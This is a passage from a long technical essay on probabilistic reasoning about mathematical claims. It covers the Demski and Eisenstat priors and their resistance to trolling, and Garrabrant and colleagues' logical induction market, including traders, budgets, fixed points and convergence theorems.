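1. Fix a probability of being the next draw, μ, for every sentence, and make all of these probabilities greater than 0.
2. Draw sentences from μ one after another, and discard any sentence that contradicts the earlier ones by propositional logic alone.
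3. Read the resulting endless list as the order in which nature announces facts. The probability of X is the chance that X appears anywhere on the list.
4. When the first theorem T arrives, condition on "the first announcement is T". When the second theorem arrives, condition on the statement that it is the second announcement, and so on.

Restricting the check to propositional logic makes the prior computable, because a program can carry out the check and estimate roughly how many draws it needs. If μ(X) is 0.01, for example, the chance that X doesn't come up in 1,000 draws is less than 1 in 20,000. When X does come up, either the process accepts it or the list already implies "not X", so later draws can't change the result.

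The fourth step stops the troll. After any series of announcements, the reasoner's beliefs are those the process would produce if it continued from the announced sentences. If those sentences do not settle X by propositional logic, the next draw can be X, so the probability of X is at least μ(X). The next draw can also be "not X", so the probability of X is at most 1 − μ(not X).

With μ(X) = 0.01 and μ(not X) = 0.002, the probability of X has to stay between 0.01 and 0.998 until the announcements settle it. That range, from odds of 1:99 to odds of 499:1, leaves room for the odds to double fifteen times. Most sentences have even less protection. The values of μ sum to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a μ of 0.01 or more. If μ halves with each additional bit of length, a 60-bit sentence has a lower bound of about 10⁻¹⁸. For any claim that takes some effort to write down, the bounds alone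 would allow swings as bad in practice as the original ones.

The bounds are a weak guarantee, but the same mechanism also makes later announcements matter less. With the two values above, and ignoring every sentence except X, Y and their negations, X starts with a probability of 0.01/0.012, or about 0.833. Once the reasoner hears "X implies Y", drawing "not Y" first would rule X out. The probability of X falls to about 0.595 if Y and "not Y" each have a μ of 0.008, but only to about 0.8326 if each has a μ of 0.00001, because X or its negation will almost always be drawn before either of them. Only a few sentences have a large μ, so the troll soon runs out of implications that have much effect.

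### Why the beliefs settle

Demski's convergence argument makes this precise. For any claim X that the announcements never settle and any small margin ε, there is a finite set of sentences, including X, whose μ values add up to more than 1 − μ(X)·ε/2. A reader of Demski's post suggested choosing the set this way, which simplifies the original argument. For example, if μ(X) is 0.01 and ε is 0.02, the sentences outside the set have a total μ below 0.0001. Each draw is then at least 100 times as likely to be X as to be a sentence outside the set, so the chance that X is drawn before any of those sentences is above 0.99.

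A finite collection of sentences allows only finitely many combinations of true and false. Announcements can rule out combinations but never restore them, so after some day they rule out no more. Now compare the reasoner's beliefs on any two later days, using the same series of draws for both. As long as the draws stay within the collection, the process accepts and rejects the same sentences on both days. The results can differ only if a draw from outside the collection comes before X, which has probability below ε/2. So the probability of X moves by less than ε from that day on, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, the probability converges.

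The limit doesn't depend on the order of the announcements either, because the combinations that survive depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces. A troll therefore leaves the reasoner with the same beliefs in the limit as any other speaker who eventually states the same facts. If the speaker eventually states every theorem of PA, the limit is a probability distribution over complete consistent extensions of PA, so it is coherent even though the prior respects only propositional logic.

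No program can work out in general when the beliefs will have settled to within a given margin, and the same is true of a logical inductor's prices. The troll can still cause large swings before then. Eisenstat's result guarantees that these swings eventually die out for each claim, and Garrabrant's proof shows that an ordinary computable Bayesian can't guarantee this.

### What the prior assumes and what it can't learn

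The reasoner gets this stability by assuming that facts are drawn from one fixed distribution, μ. The proof holds even if that assumption is false, and even against an adversary. But after a thousand announcements of the form "X implies Y", the reasoner still expects the next one to be drawn from μ, minus whatever the earlier ones exclude. In the ball pit, it would go on expecting red balls from someone who has shown it only blue ones. It also expects to hear every claim or its negation eventually, including claims that PA leaves open. A source that announces only theorems will never settle those.

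The drawing process also handles statistical patterns badly. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, a note from a December 2013 workshop, explains Paul Christiano's objection to the Demski prior. In a small version, there are ten unrelated claims, and the reasoner learns that exactly nine are true. Each claim ought to have a probability of about 0.9. But the process gives the first of the ten that it draws an even chance of being true, and if that claim comes out false, it makes all the others true. A claim so short that it nearly always comes up first therefore gets a probability of about 0.5. Hahn's own example has about 10¹⁰⁰ claims, 90% of them true, and the short ones again get about 0.5. The process treats short claims as likely exceptions to a general trend only because they are short. Eisenstat's prior uses the same process, so it seems to have the same fault.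 This is a weakness in a theory of conjecture, since mathematicians often reason from how frequently a property holds among similar cases.

Researchers had already tried to improve the Demski prior by drawing programs instead of sentences. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, a 2015 post by Garrabrant, describes a version in which each draw is a program that may print an endless list of sentences, and the process adopts the whole list if it is consistent with the earlier draws. *Why the Modified Demski Prior is Better than the Original* explains the advantage with a program that prints only tautologies. The original process might draw the sentence "not everything this program prints is true" at an early stage. The sentence is false, but it may be consistent with the theory's axioms, and it would then block the correct generalization for good. In the newer version, only a contradiction with particular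 printed sentences can exclude a program, and nothing consistent contradicts a tautology. The process will therefore adopt the program at some point and trust its output before checking the proofs. The change doesn't fix everything. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* gives an argument, with an admitted gap, that the modified prior loses the good behavior of Solomonoff induction on empirical questions. (Solomonoff induction is an idealized method that predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that could have produced it.)

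In February 2018, Alex Appel tried to combine this idea with Eisenstat's in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*. Programs that print endless lists would spoil the prior's computability, because nobody knows how long to wait for a given sentence to appear. Appel's programs instead act as constraints: each reads a list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit. In every round, the process:

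1. draws a program, and adds it to a pool if it accepts the list so far in time;
2. draws a sentence, and tests every program in the pool on the list extended by that sentence and on the list extended by its negation;
3. removes any program that takes too long or rejects both extensions;
4. chooses between the sentence and its negation with probabilities proportional to the total weight of the programs that favor each, and removes the programs on the losing side.

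Eisenstat's prior is the special case in which propositional consistency is the only constraint. Another possible constraint is "never accept the negation of anything this trusted program outputs". A reasoner that updates on real theorems should gradually learn which constraints hold, because a wrong constraint drops out of the pool the first time it favors a sentence that turns out false, and the correct ones stay. The last step uses weights because enough search will always find constraints that fit every theorem so far but disagree about the next, and a coin toss between the two sides would get half of these cases wrong forever.

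The variant would also allow uncertainty about propositional logic. Eisenstat's reasoner must be certain about every formula that a truth table could settle, however long the table. Appel observes that people are uncertain about such formulas.

Appel labels most of the claims for the variant as handwaving, and a later note in the post reports that some true constraints can eventually reject both a sentence and its negation. The process then drops those constraints, so the reasoner becomes nearly certain that a rule that has always held will one day fail. Appel suggests a repair but doesn't prove that it works. The lower bound on the probability of X doesn't carry over directly either. In Eisenstat's process, an undecided X goes on the list if it is drawn, but in Appel's the weights could still favor "not X" by an arbitrarily large margin. So it isn't clear that the variant is untrollable.

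### A speaker the listener can't fully interpret

In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard* (2020), Demski argues that no computable Bayesian can, in full generality, learn a speaker's habits and draw the right conclusions from them. He considers a listener who hears a series of statements, and he sets three requirements. The listener should give some probability to each computable way of listing statements that the speaker might follow. It should believe that the speaker is honest, so that X is certain once the speaker has said it. And the probabilities it gives to a claim and its negation should not add up to more than 1.

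Together, these conditions conflict with computability. The first requires the listener to give some probability to a speaker who will eventually state every theorem of PA. Some finite run of statements would raise this probability above 0.9. The listener must then give every theorem a probability above 0.9, because it expects an honest speaker to state that theorem eventually. It must therefore give every refutable sentence a probability below 0.1. These probabilities would again separate the theorems from the refutable sentences.

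The difficulty arises because the listener can't work out everything the speaker will ever say, and honesty ties the listener's present beliefs to all of those future statements. This is so even if the listener knows exactly which program the speaker runs and can work out each statement just before it comes. Eisenstat's prior avoids this difficulty by failing the first condition. It gives probability 0 to a speaker who states all the theorems of PA and nothing else, because the reasoner expects every open question to get an answer.

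Demski's post had no practical example of the failure, and *The Impossibility of Rationally Analyzing Partisan News* (2023) tried to supply one from journalism. One commenter asked for a mathematical definition of the case and a proof. Another pointed out that readers can often bypass the filter by reading the law, court ruling or scientific paper themselves. A mathematician can similarly search for proofs, but still has to choose which proofs to look for first.

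Another response is to stop requiring Bayes' rule. Demski had required it because he thought that an agent that revised its beliefs in any other way would want to rewrite itself, but he withdrew this argument in *Questioning GLS-Coherence* in June 2016. An agent can approve of its future beliefs by deferring to them, which means that its current probability for a claim, given that its future self assigns the claim probability p, is also p. Deferring in this way is equivalent to conditioning on the proofs only if the agent already knows how its future self will react to each one. A logically uncertain agent usually doesn't know this, because the reaction depends on calculations it hasn't done yet. It can therefore trust a future self that revises its beliefs in some way other than conditioning.

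## Logical induction: prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Logical induction gives up Bayes' rule but still treats probabilities as prices. Every day, the reasoner publishes prices for sentences and must buy or sell shares at those prices. It can revise them in any way, provided that no efficient trading program can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. Yuan calls this a weak "no Dutch book" condition. Garrabrant and colleagues made the condition exact in 2016 and described a program that satisfies it.

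### The market and its traders

A deductive process is a program that publishes a finite, growing list of proved sentences, updated each day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Arbital's *Logical Induction (incomplete)*, a companion to the paper, places the reasoner "downstream of a theorem prover". The process finds proofs, and the reasoner assigns prices to sentences that are not yet on the list.

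The price list for day n, written Pₙ, gives every sentence a rational number from 0 to 1. On day n, anyone can buy or sell $1 shares in φ, like those in the Dutch book argument, for Pₙ(φ) dollars each. In Garrabrant and colleagues' program, only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 each day, so the program can write out the whole list.

A trading strategy for day n has a formula for the number of shares of each sentence to buy, where a negative number means selling. The formula can use prices from any day up to and including day n. For example, a strategy for day 7 might buy max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) shares of φ. If φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, it buys 0.3 shares. The formulas can combine prices and fixed numbers only by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two values, and computing 1/max(1, x), which never divides by zero. These formulas are continuous,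 so a small enough change in the prices changes the number of shares only slightly.

A trader is a program that produces one strategy for each day. It is efficient if its running time on day n is at most some fixed polynomial in n, such as 5n³ steps. This limit grows with n, so an efficient trader can compute the nth digit of pi on day n, but no known method would let it compute the 2ⁿth digit in time.

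The definition uses worlds to value a trader's shares before anyone knows which sentences are true. A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it labels all the sentences published by then true and treats "and", "or" and "not" correctly. As with Eisenstat's prior, this check uses only propositional logic. No plausible world makes both φ and "not φ" true, but a world in which some digit of pi is both even and odd can stay plausible for a long time, because finding that contradiction takes some arithmetic.

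A trader has a separate net worth in each plausible world W. If the trader bought Tᵢ(φ) shares of φ on day i, then

net worth in W after day n = the sum, over days i up to n and sentences φ, of Tᵢ(φ) × (W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 otherwise. Now collect these values for every day and every world plausible on that day. The trader exploits the market if the collection has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a market that satisfies it is called a logical inductor over the deductive process in question.

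Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a market that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever and a trader who buys one share a day. Suppose the process publishes the sentence on day 8. After day 7, the trader has lost $3.50 in the worlds where the sentence is false. From day 8 on, those worlds are no longer plausible, and in the remaining worlds the trader is n/2 dollars ahead after day n. The trader exploits the market because its gains grow without limit while its losses never exceed $3.50.

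If the process never settled the sentence, the same trader would not exploit the market, because its possible losses would grow without limit along with its possible gains. After day n, it would be n/2 dollars ahead in some plausible worlds and n/2 dollars behind in others.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the process never settles. Suppose PA proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a share in φ costs 20 cents and a share in ψ costs 30 cents. Once the process has published "φ or ψ", the two shares together are worth at least $1 in every plausible world, so a trader that can keep buying such pairs for 50 cents exploits the market.

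### A trader that buys both sides

Another trader buys shares of both a fixed claim φ and its negation whenever their prices add up to less than $1. To keep its orders continuous, it buys max(0, 1 − Pₙ(φ) − Pₙ(not φ)) shares of each. The table shows its trading over four days.

| Day | Price of φ | Price of not φ | Shares of each | Cost | Certain payout | Total gain so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
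| 1 | $0.40 | $0.40 | 0.20 | $0.16 | $0.20 | $0.04 |
| 2 | $0.45 | $0.45 | 0.10 | $0.09 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
| 3 | $0.55 | $0.50 | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0.05 |
| 4 | $0.30 | $0.60 | 0.10 | $0.09 | $0.10 | $0.06 |

The payout is certain because exactly one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world. If the two prices add up to g less than $1, the trader buys g shares of each sentence. It gains g on each pair, for a total of g², and never loses money.

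Suppose the gap were 10 cents or more on infinitely many days. The trader would gain at least one cent on each of those days, so its gains would grow without limit and it would exploit the market. In a logical inductor, the gap can therefore reach 10 cents on only finitely many days, and the same is true of any other fixed gap. A second trader sells both shares when the prices add up to more than $1. Because neither trader can exploit the market, the sum of the prices must approach $1.

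This trader needs no information about φ. Garrabrant and colleagues think this is one of the main reasons the method works. A trader in a logical inductor can correct one small inconsistency in the prices without trading on any other sentences, whereas each hypothesis in Solomonoff induction has to predict everything the reasoner will observe.

Arbital mentions a trivial way of assigning probabilities that any good definition should reject: 1 to whatever the process has proved, 0 to whatever it has refuted, and 1/2 to everything else. The trader in the table gains nothing from these prices, since 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But if PA leaves two sentences φ and ψ open in every combination, then "φ and ψ", "φ and not ψ" and "not φ" each cost 50 cents, and exactly one of them is true in any plausible world. A trader that sells one share of each every day takes in $1.50 and owes $1, so it gains 50 cents a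 day forever, and the trivial method fails the criterion.

### Combining all the traders into one

The reasoner has to resist every efficient trader, including ones nobody has thought of. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm does this by simulating them. No program can tell in general which other programs run in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs of a program and a polynomial, and each pair defines a trader. To find a trader's trades for day n, the algorithm runs its program for as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trades that day. Every efficient trader appears on this list. Trader number k starts trading on day k, so the algorithm only has to handle finitely many traders at a time.

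The algorithm could simply add up all their orders, but some traders on the list lose money without limit, and their losses could hide the gains of a successful one. A budget rule prevents this. Suppose a trader has a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world W, let R be b plus the trader's net worth in W so far, and let L be the amount that today's order would lose in W. The rule multiplies the whole order by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds, of

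1 / max(1, L/R).

Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 is 60 cents down in its worst plausible world, and today it places an order that would lose another 80 cents there. The rule halves the order, so the trader can lose only its remaining 40 cents. Because the full order would have exceeded the budget, the rule also stops the trader from trading on any later day, even if the next proof shows that the world was impossible. A trader with a series of good bets that settle slowly may therefore have to wait for a proof to settle one bet before it places the next.

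The rule never changes the orders of a trader whose losses stay below its budget. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but the algorithm doesn't know what the limit is. It therefore includes a version of every trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, another with $3, and so on. It multiplies the orders of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b) and adds everything up. (There are infinitely many budgets, but the program can calculate an amount that no trader could have lost by day n. Larger budgets have no effect yet, so it can add their weights with the formula for a geometric series.)

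The result is a single combined trader that can never lose more than $2, because the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b is 2. It also receives a fraction of each member's gains, equal to that member's weight. For example, trader 3 with a budget of $2 has a weight of 1/32. If it were $96 ahead in some plausible world, the combined trader would be ahead by at least $96/32 − $2 = $1 in the same world. So if any efficient trader exploits the market, the combined trader does too, and the algorithm only has to set prices that this one trader cannot exploit.

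### The fixed point

The prices for day n should leave the combined trader with almost nothing to gain, but its orders depend on those same prices. A market with one sentence shows how to find such prices.

Suppose that only traders 1 and 2 are interested in φ. At a price of p, trader 1 orders 0.9 − p shares, so it buys below 90 cents and sells above. Trader 2 orders 0.3 − p shares. Adding up the weights of all its budgets gives trader 1 a weight of 1/2 and trader 2 a weight of 1/4. The combined order is

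½(0.9 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p,

which is zero when p = 0.70. At that price, trader 1 buys a tenth of a share after weighting and trader 2 sells a tenth of a share. The combined trader holds nothing, so it can't gain anything whether φ is true or false.

The price moves when a trader loses money. Suppose trader 2 makes bad bets on other sentences and loses between $3 and $4 in some plausible world. The budget rule stops its $1, $2 and $3 versions, and the remaining versions have a total weight of 1/32. The orders for φ now cancel at a price of about 0.86, which is much closer to the price that trader 1 favors. In general, each further dollar that a trader loses in its worst plausible world halves its influence on all prices.

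Sometimes the orders don't cancel at any price. If the combined trader buys 0.2 shares of φ at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1. The trader can't profit, because a share never pays more than $1. If the trader sells at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $0, and again the trader can't profit.

With many sentences, an order for one can depend on the prices of all the others, so it isn't obvious that suitable prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they do by considering a rule that adjusts each price:

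new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices, cut off at 0 and 1.

In the one-sentence market, a starting price of 0.50 leads to an order of 0.15 shares and a new price of 0.65. The next prices are 0.6875 and about 0.697, and they approach 0.70. In a larger market, the adjustments may cycle instead of converging. But by Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a continuous rule that maps a cube to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here each point is a price list, and the cube has one dimension for each sentence in the order. At a price list that the rule leaves unchanged, the combined trader buys shares only at $1 and sells them only at $0, so it gains nothing in any world.

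An exact fixed point may involve irrational prices, so the algorithm uses an approximation. On day n, it tries lists of rational prices one after another until it finds one at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. This limit is loose at first. On day 2 it is 25 cents, and in the one-sentence market even a price of $1 is acceptable, because the combined trader would sell 0.225 shares and gain at most 22.5 cents. By day 10 the limit is about a tenth of a cent, and the price has to be within half a cent of $0.70.

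The allowances ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … add up to $1, so the combined trader never gains more than $1 in total. It therefore doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader. The proof also shows that trader k with a budget of b dollars can never gain more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. That limit is $96 for trader 3 with a budget of $2, but about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for trader 100 with a budget of $1.

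### Why orders must be continuous

Suppose a trader could buy one share of φ whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. At 49 cents it would buy and gain 51 cents if φ were true, and at 50 cents it would sell and gain 50 cents if φ were false. At every price, it would gain at least 50 cents in some world. The price adjustment rule would have no fixed point, because the trader's order would jump from buying to selling without passing through zero.

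A continuous trader can do nearly the same thing. It can buy a full share at 49 cents or less, sell a full share at 51 cents or more, and change its order gradually in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so it can't exploit that price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the continuity requirement as giving traders only finite precision, because a small enough price change barely changes their orders.

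With some sentences, the trader that jumps would make a real profit and not merely a possible one. Let χₙ say "the price of χₙ on day n is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader has bought it. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader has sold it. So the trader gains at least 50 cents whatever the price is, and no pricing method could stop it. (Continuity is also what allows a logical inductor to have sensible beliefs about its own prices.)

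Garrabrant and colleagues mention other ways to set up the market. Traders could state which trades they would accept, with more than one acceptable at some prices. Or, instead of seeing the prices, they could see random truth values drawn with the market's probabilities. The general approach resembles earlier work. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used a similar market in 2012 to learn to bet on events, and defensive forecasting, a method from statistics, picks probabilities that a given betting strategy can't profit from.

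### What the criterion still allows

In the ordinary Dutch book argument, a reasoner fails if any set of bets guarantees a loss, however small the loss and however hard the bets are to find. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, present their criterion as a weaker version of this requirement. A reasoner fails it only if an efficient trader can make unlimited gains while risking a limited amount. They designed the criterion so that a program can compute the probabilities and nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. They then showed that the criterion implies ten other properties people had wanted from such probabilities.

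The weaker requirement deals with Eells's objection that a bookie only needs to know one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. A bookie who has secretly computed one digit of pi can still take the reasoner's money, but only a finite amount, which the criterion allows. A bookie with an efficient method for computing endlessly many digits could otherwise win an unlimited amount, so the prices must eventually reflect the digits that method produces.

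No computable market could satisfy the criterion if it covered every computable trader. Given enough time, a trader could run the market's own program, calculate the price of χₙ in advance, and buy or sell one share accordingly. This order is a fixed number, so it meets the continuity requirement. The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time, and it could limit its risk by waiting for the deductive process to settle each bet before placing the next. Similarly, no logical inductor for PA can run in polynomial time, because an efficient trader could then predict its prices.

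Because of this weakening, the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if someone changes its prices on finitely many days. For example, it could price "1 + 1 = 2" at 0 for the first million days. A trader that bought one share a day would make a million dollars without spending anything, but the market would still satisfy the criterion if its later prices were good enough. On any given day, φ and "not φ" can each cost 40 cents, as in the table.

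The Dutch book argument was meant to show that a person's current probabilities are at fault if they don't add up, but the logical induction criterion shows only that the person can't go on making the same mistake forever. Someone who has to bet on a conjecture tomorrow therefore needs a further argument that the market has already had enough time to correct such mistakes. The algorithm's explicit limits on each trader's gains do apply from the start, but most of them are too large to be reassuring.

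Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, summarizes the criterion as the condition that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. This agrees with the 2016 definition but omits the continuity requirement and the plausible worlds that define the risk. Levine introduces the criterion while discussing programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One such program cooperates only if it finds a proof in time that its opponent will cooperate. Levine suggests that a logical inductor could give the program a degree of confidence while it is still searching. This is a natural use for the prices, but a single game takes place on a single day, so the criterion alone doesn't guarantee that the confidence is reasonable.

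### A criterion that forbids less

A logical inductor's prices converge to a coherent limit. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that a reasoner who started with those limiting prices and never changed them would fail the logical induction criterion.

Suppose PA leaves open every combination of truth values for an endless series of claims. With coherent prices, either the first claim or its negation costs at most 50 cents. The cheaper of the two can be joined with the second claim or with its negation, and at least one of these conjunctions costs at most 25 cents. The next step gives one that costs at most 12.5 cents, and so on. A trader that buys one share at each of these prices spends at most $1 in total. In the world where all the cheap choices are true, every share pays $1. The deductive process never rules out that world, so the trader's possible gains have no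 limit. The trader in the post has to find the cheap conjunctions from the prices, so it works through all the combinations at each stage.

Unlike a fixed price list, a market with adjustable prices can defend against the trader by raising the price of a conjunction on the day the trader wants to buy it.

The result seems more odd than damaging, because the trader's gain is unlimited only in a world that has probability 0 at the limiting prices. The definition of exploitation is arguably too strict here, since it counts the trader's success in any plausible world, however unlikely. Researchers have since discussed a weaker criterion that more markets satisfy, including constant price lists.

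The change may make little difference in practice. One participant in the discussion reported a proof, which they credited mostly to Eisenstat, that if a method for turning a deductive process's announcements into prices satisfies the weaker criterion for every deductive process, it also satisfies the original one for every deductive process. This result is not established, because the proof was unpublished at the time and the theorem may need further technical assumptions.

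A constant list is not a counterexample. Even if the list is coherent for PA, another process could output PA's theorems together with a sentence that PA leaves open and that the list prices at 60 cents. A trader could then buy that sentence every day for 40 cents less than it is worth. To be right from the start, the list would have to depend on which process the reasoner would face.

This suggests that the requirement to work with every process is the more important part of the definition. Without it, someone could design the prices around one particular process, using advance knowledge instead of learning. The 2016 criterion is defined for only one process at a time, but the algorithm works for all of them. It receives only statements of the form "sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true", with no indication of what the sentences mean. It learns about arithmetic if the statements come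 from PA and about sets if they come from set theory. Garrabrant and colleagues note that some of the sentences could stand for the pixels of a webcam image.

### The cost of computing the prices

Nobody uses the algorithm to assign probabilities to real conjectures. Garrabrant and colleagues say it is not intended for practical use and call its running time "abysmal". They don't give a formula for it, because the running time depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the rational numbers. Arbital explains that "computable" refers to a hypothetical computer with no fixed limit on its memory or time.

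If the combined trader places orders for 20 sentences and the algorithm considers only prices in whole cents, there are 101²⁰ possible price lists, which is more than 10⁴⁰. Even a computer that checked 10¹⁸ of them per second would need several hundred trillion years to try them all. Whole cents also soon become too coarse, because by day 30 the combined trader is allowed to gain only about a billionth of a dollar. To apply the budget rule, the algorithm must also examine the plausible ways of labeling the sentences true or false, and 20 unrelated sentences have about a million of these.

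The list of traders causes another delay. There are about 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are 100 bits long, so a useful trader of that length might be number 10³⁰ on the list. It would join the market on day 10³⁰, with an extremely small weight. A logical inductor finds new theories only by going through all possible programs in this way.

Restricting the market to faster traders, such as those that take at most n² steps on day n, would reduce the computation needed to run it, but the prices would then only have to reflect patterns that such traders can find. The general method would still work, since the budget rule and the search for a fixed point apply to any list of traders that a program can produce.

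The algorithm also can't focus its computation on a chosen question. Someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) can't direct it to sentences related to the conjecture. Savage's bettor had to decide whether a digit of pi was worth computing, but the algorithm has no way to weigh the computation an answer requires against the answer's value.

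Garrabrant and colleagues compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which no computer can run but which has influenced practical methods that combine the predictions of many models. They hope logical induction will be similarly useful, and that economists and game theorists can already use it in place of logically omniscient agents in their models. They prove most of their results from the criterion alone, so those results hold for any market that satisfies it.

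## What a logical inductor's prices converge to, and how fast

Suppose the price of a sentence φ keeps falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A troll can make a computable Bayesian's probabilities oscillate like this by stating theorems in a suitable order. No order of theorems can make a logical inductor's prices do so, because a simple trader would exploit them by buying below 40 cents and selling above 60. Garrabrant and colleagues use this argument to prove that every price converges.

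### Why each price settles

The trader's orders have to change continuously with the price, so it buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells gradually as the price rises from 55 to 60. It also never holds more than one share. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would profit from every swing, but its possible losses would grow without limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

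Every purchase is at least 5 cents below 50 cents, and every sale is at least 5 cents above it. After any number of days, then,

cash ≥ −$0.50 + $0.05 × (number of shares bought and sold so far).

The trader is never down more than 50 cents, because the shares it holds can't be worth less than zero. It earns at least 10 cents from the purchase and sale in each full swing, so endless swings would make its gains unlimited. It only reacts to the current price, so it doesn't have to predict the swings. It also takes its profit in cash, so the argument works even if PA neither proves nor disproves φ. The same argument applies to any other pair of levels, and a price that can't keep crossing any pair of levels must converge.

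For the 2016 algorithm, the number of swings also has a calculable limit. The third trader on the algorithm's list, with a budget of $2, can never gain more than $96. If the trader above were third, the price of φ could make fewer than 1,000 full swings between 40 and 60 cents, and if it were hundredth, the limit would be above 10³². These limits don't restrict when the last swing happens, so the price could stay at 38 cents for a trillion years before it.

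### The limit is coherent

P∞(φ) denotes the limit of φ's price. By a theorem of Gaifman's, P∞ is coherent if it gives 1 to every theorem, gives 0 to every refutable sentence, and satisfies P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) whenever PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

Suppose the last condition fails, and the prices of φ, ψ and "φ or ψ" converge to 30, 20 and 60 cents. Once the published theorems rule out φ and ψ both being true, a trader can buy one share of each for about 50 cents in total and sell a share of "φ or ψ" for about 60. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains about 10 cents and can repeat the trade every day. If a theorem's price converged to 90 cents, a trader could similarly gain about 10 cents per share by buying it every day after it is published.

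These traders must not start trading until the prices are close to their limits, so Garrabrant and colleagues write a suitable starting date into the trader's code. Nobody has to know the date, because no efficient trader, including the one with the right date, can exploit the market. The proof therefore shows that such a date exists without giving a way to find it.

A reasoner can be right about theorems in the limit just by raising each theorem's price to $1 when its proof appears. The approximations to the Demski prior also have a coherent limit. The main advantage Garrabrant and colleagues claim for logical induction is that its prices become reasonable before the proofs appear.

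### High prices before the proofs

If an efficient program can list a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1 as n grows. This result is called provability induction. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although PA can't prove this in general. Let φₙ be the claim that it outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Running the program on input n gives a PA proof of φₙ, but suppose that proof only appears on day 2ⁿ. Because φₙ is easy to write down, its price on day n still approaches 1.

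To see why, consider a trader that waits for a day n on which φₙ costs less than 90 cents. It buys one share, holds it until the proof appears, and then waits for the next such day. It gains more than 10 cents each time and never risks more than 90 cents. If φₙ cost less than 90 cents on infinitely many days, the trader would exploit the market.

The argument depends on the trader waiting a very long time to be paid. The criterion allows this because it has no interest rate, so a dollar earned after 2¹⁰⁰ days counts as much as a dollar earned tomorrow. If the trader buys its first share on day 5, the proof arrives on day 32. A share bought on day 32 pays on day 2³², over 11 million years later, and the next one would take far longer. Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose this trader to make the proof easy, and that a cleverer one could exploit the market faster.

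"Logical Induction" compares the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan had often found without proof. After enough of them had turned out correct, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof.

Matching the nth sentence with the nth day is somewhat arbitrary. An efficient program can also list φ₂, φ₄, φ₆ and so on, so the price of φ₂ₙ on day n approaches 1 too, as does the price of the sentence numbered n². The prices also stay high, in that the lowest price of φₙ from day n onward approaches 1 as n grows.

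Prices also come to reflect relationships between claims. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of seven claims, and PA proves that exactly three claims in each group are true, but finding out which three takes a very long time. The total of the seven prices for group n on day n then approaches $3 as n grows. News about one claim can still change its price, but the other prices have to adjust to keep the total close to $3.

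### Digits that look random

Provability induction doesn't help when some claims in a sequence are true and others are false in no obvious pattern. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, ψₙ is the claim that the digit of pi at place Ack(n,n) is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast. Ack(3,3) is only 61, but Ack(4,4) is a tower of seven 2s, each the exponent of the one below, minus 3. If the sequence of truth values is pseudorandom with frequency 0.10, the price of ψₙ on day n approaches 0.10.

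The definition of "pseudorandom" uses weightings. A weighting gives each claim a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting simply selects infinitely many of the claims. An efficient program must supply the formula for each weight, which can depend continuously on prices up to day n, just as a trader's orders can. Let tₙ be 1 if the nth claim is true and 0 if it is false. A sequence of claims that PA settles is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

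(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) approaches p.

So no efficient method can select claims that are true more often, or less often, than the rest.

Suppose that ψₙ costs less than 8 cents on infinitely many days. A trader can buy on those days, holding at most one share's worth of unsettled claims to limit its risk. The sizes of its orders are a weighting, so about 10% of its shares pay out in the long run. It pays at most 8 cents for shares worth 10 cents on average, so its gains grow without limit.

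The result assumes that a tenth of pi's digits are 7s and that no efficient method can find places where 7s are more common. Nobody has proved either assumption. If such a method exists, the prices must reflect it. The definition also depends on the market, because the weightings can use its prices.

The price of one of these claims could therefore start anywhere, then stay close to 10 cents for an extremely long time, and finally go to 0 or 1 when the calculation is done. The theorem guarantees a price close to 10 cents on day n only for large enough n.

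### What calibration requires

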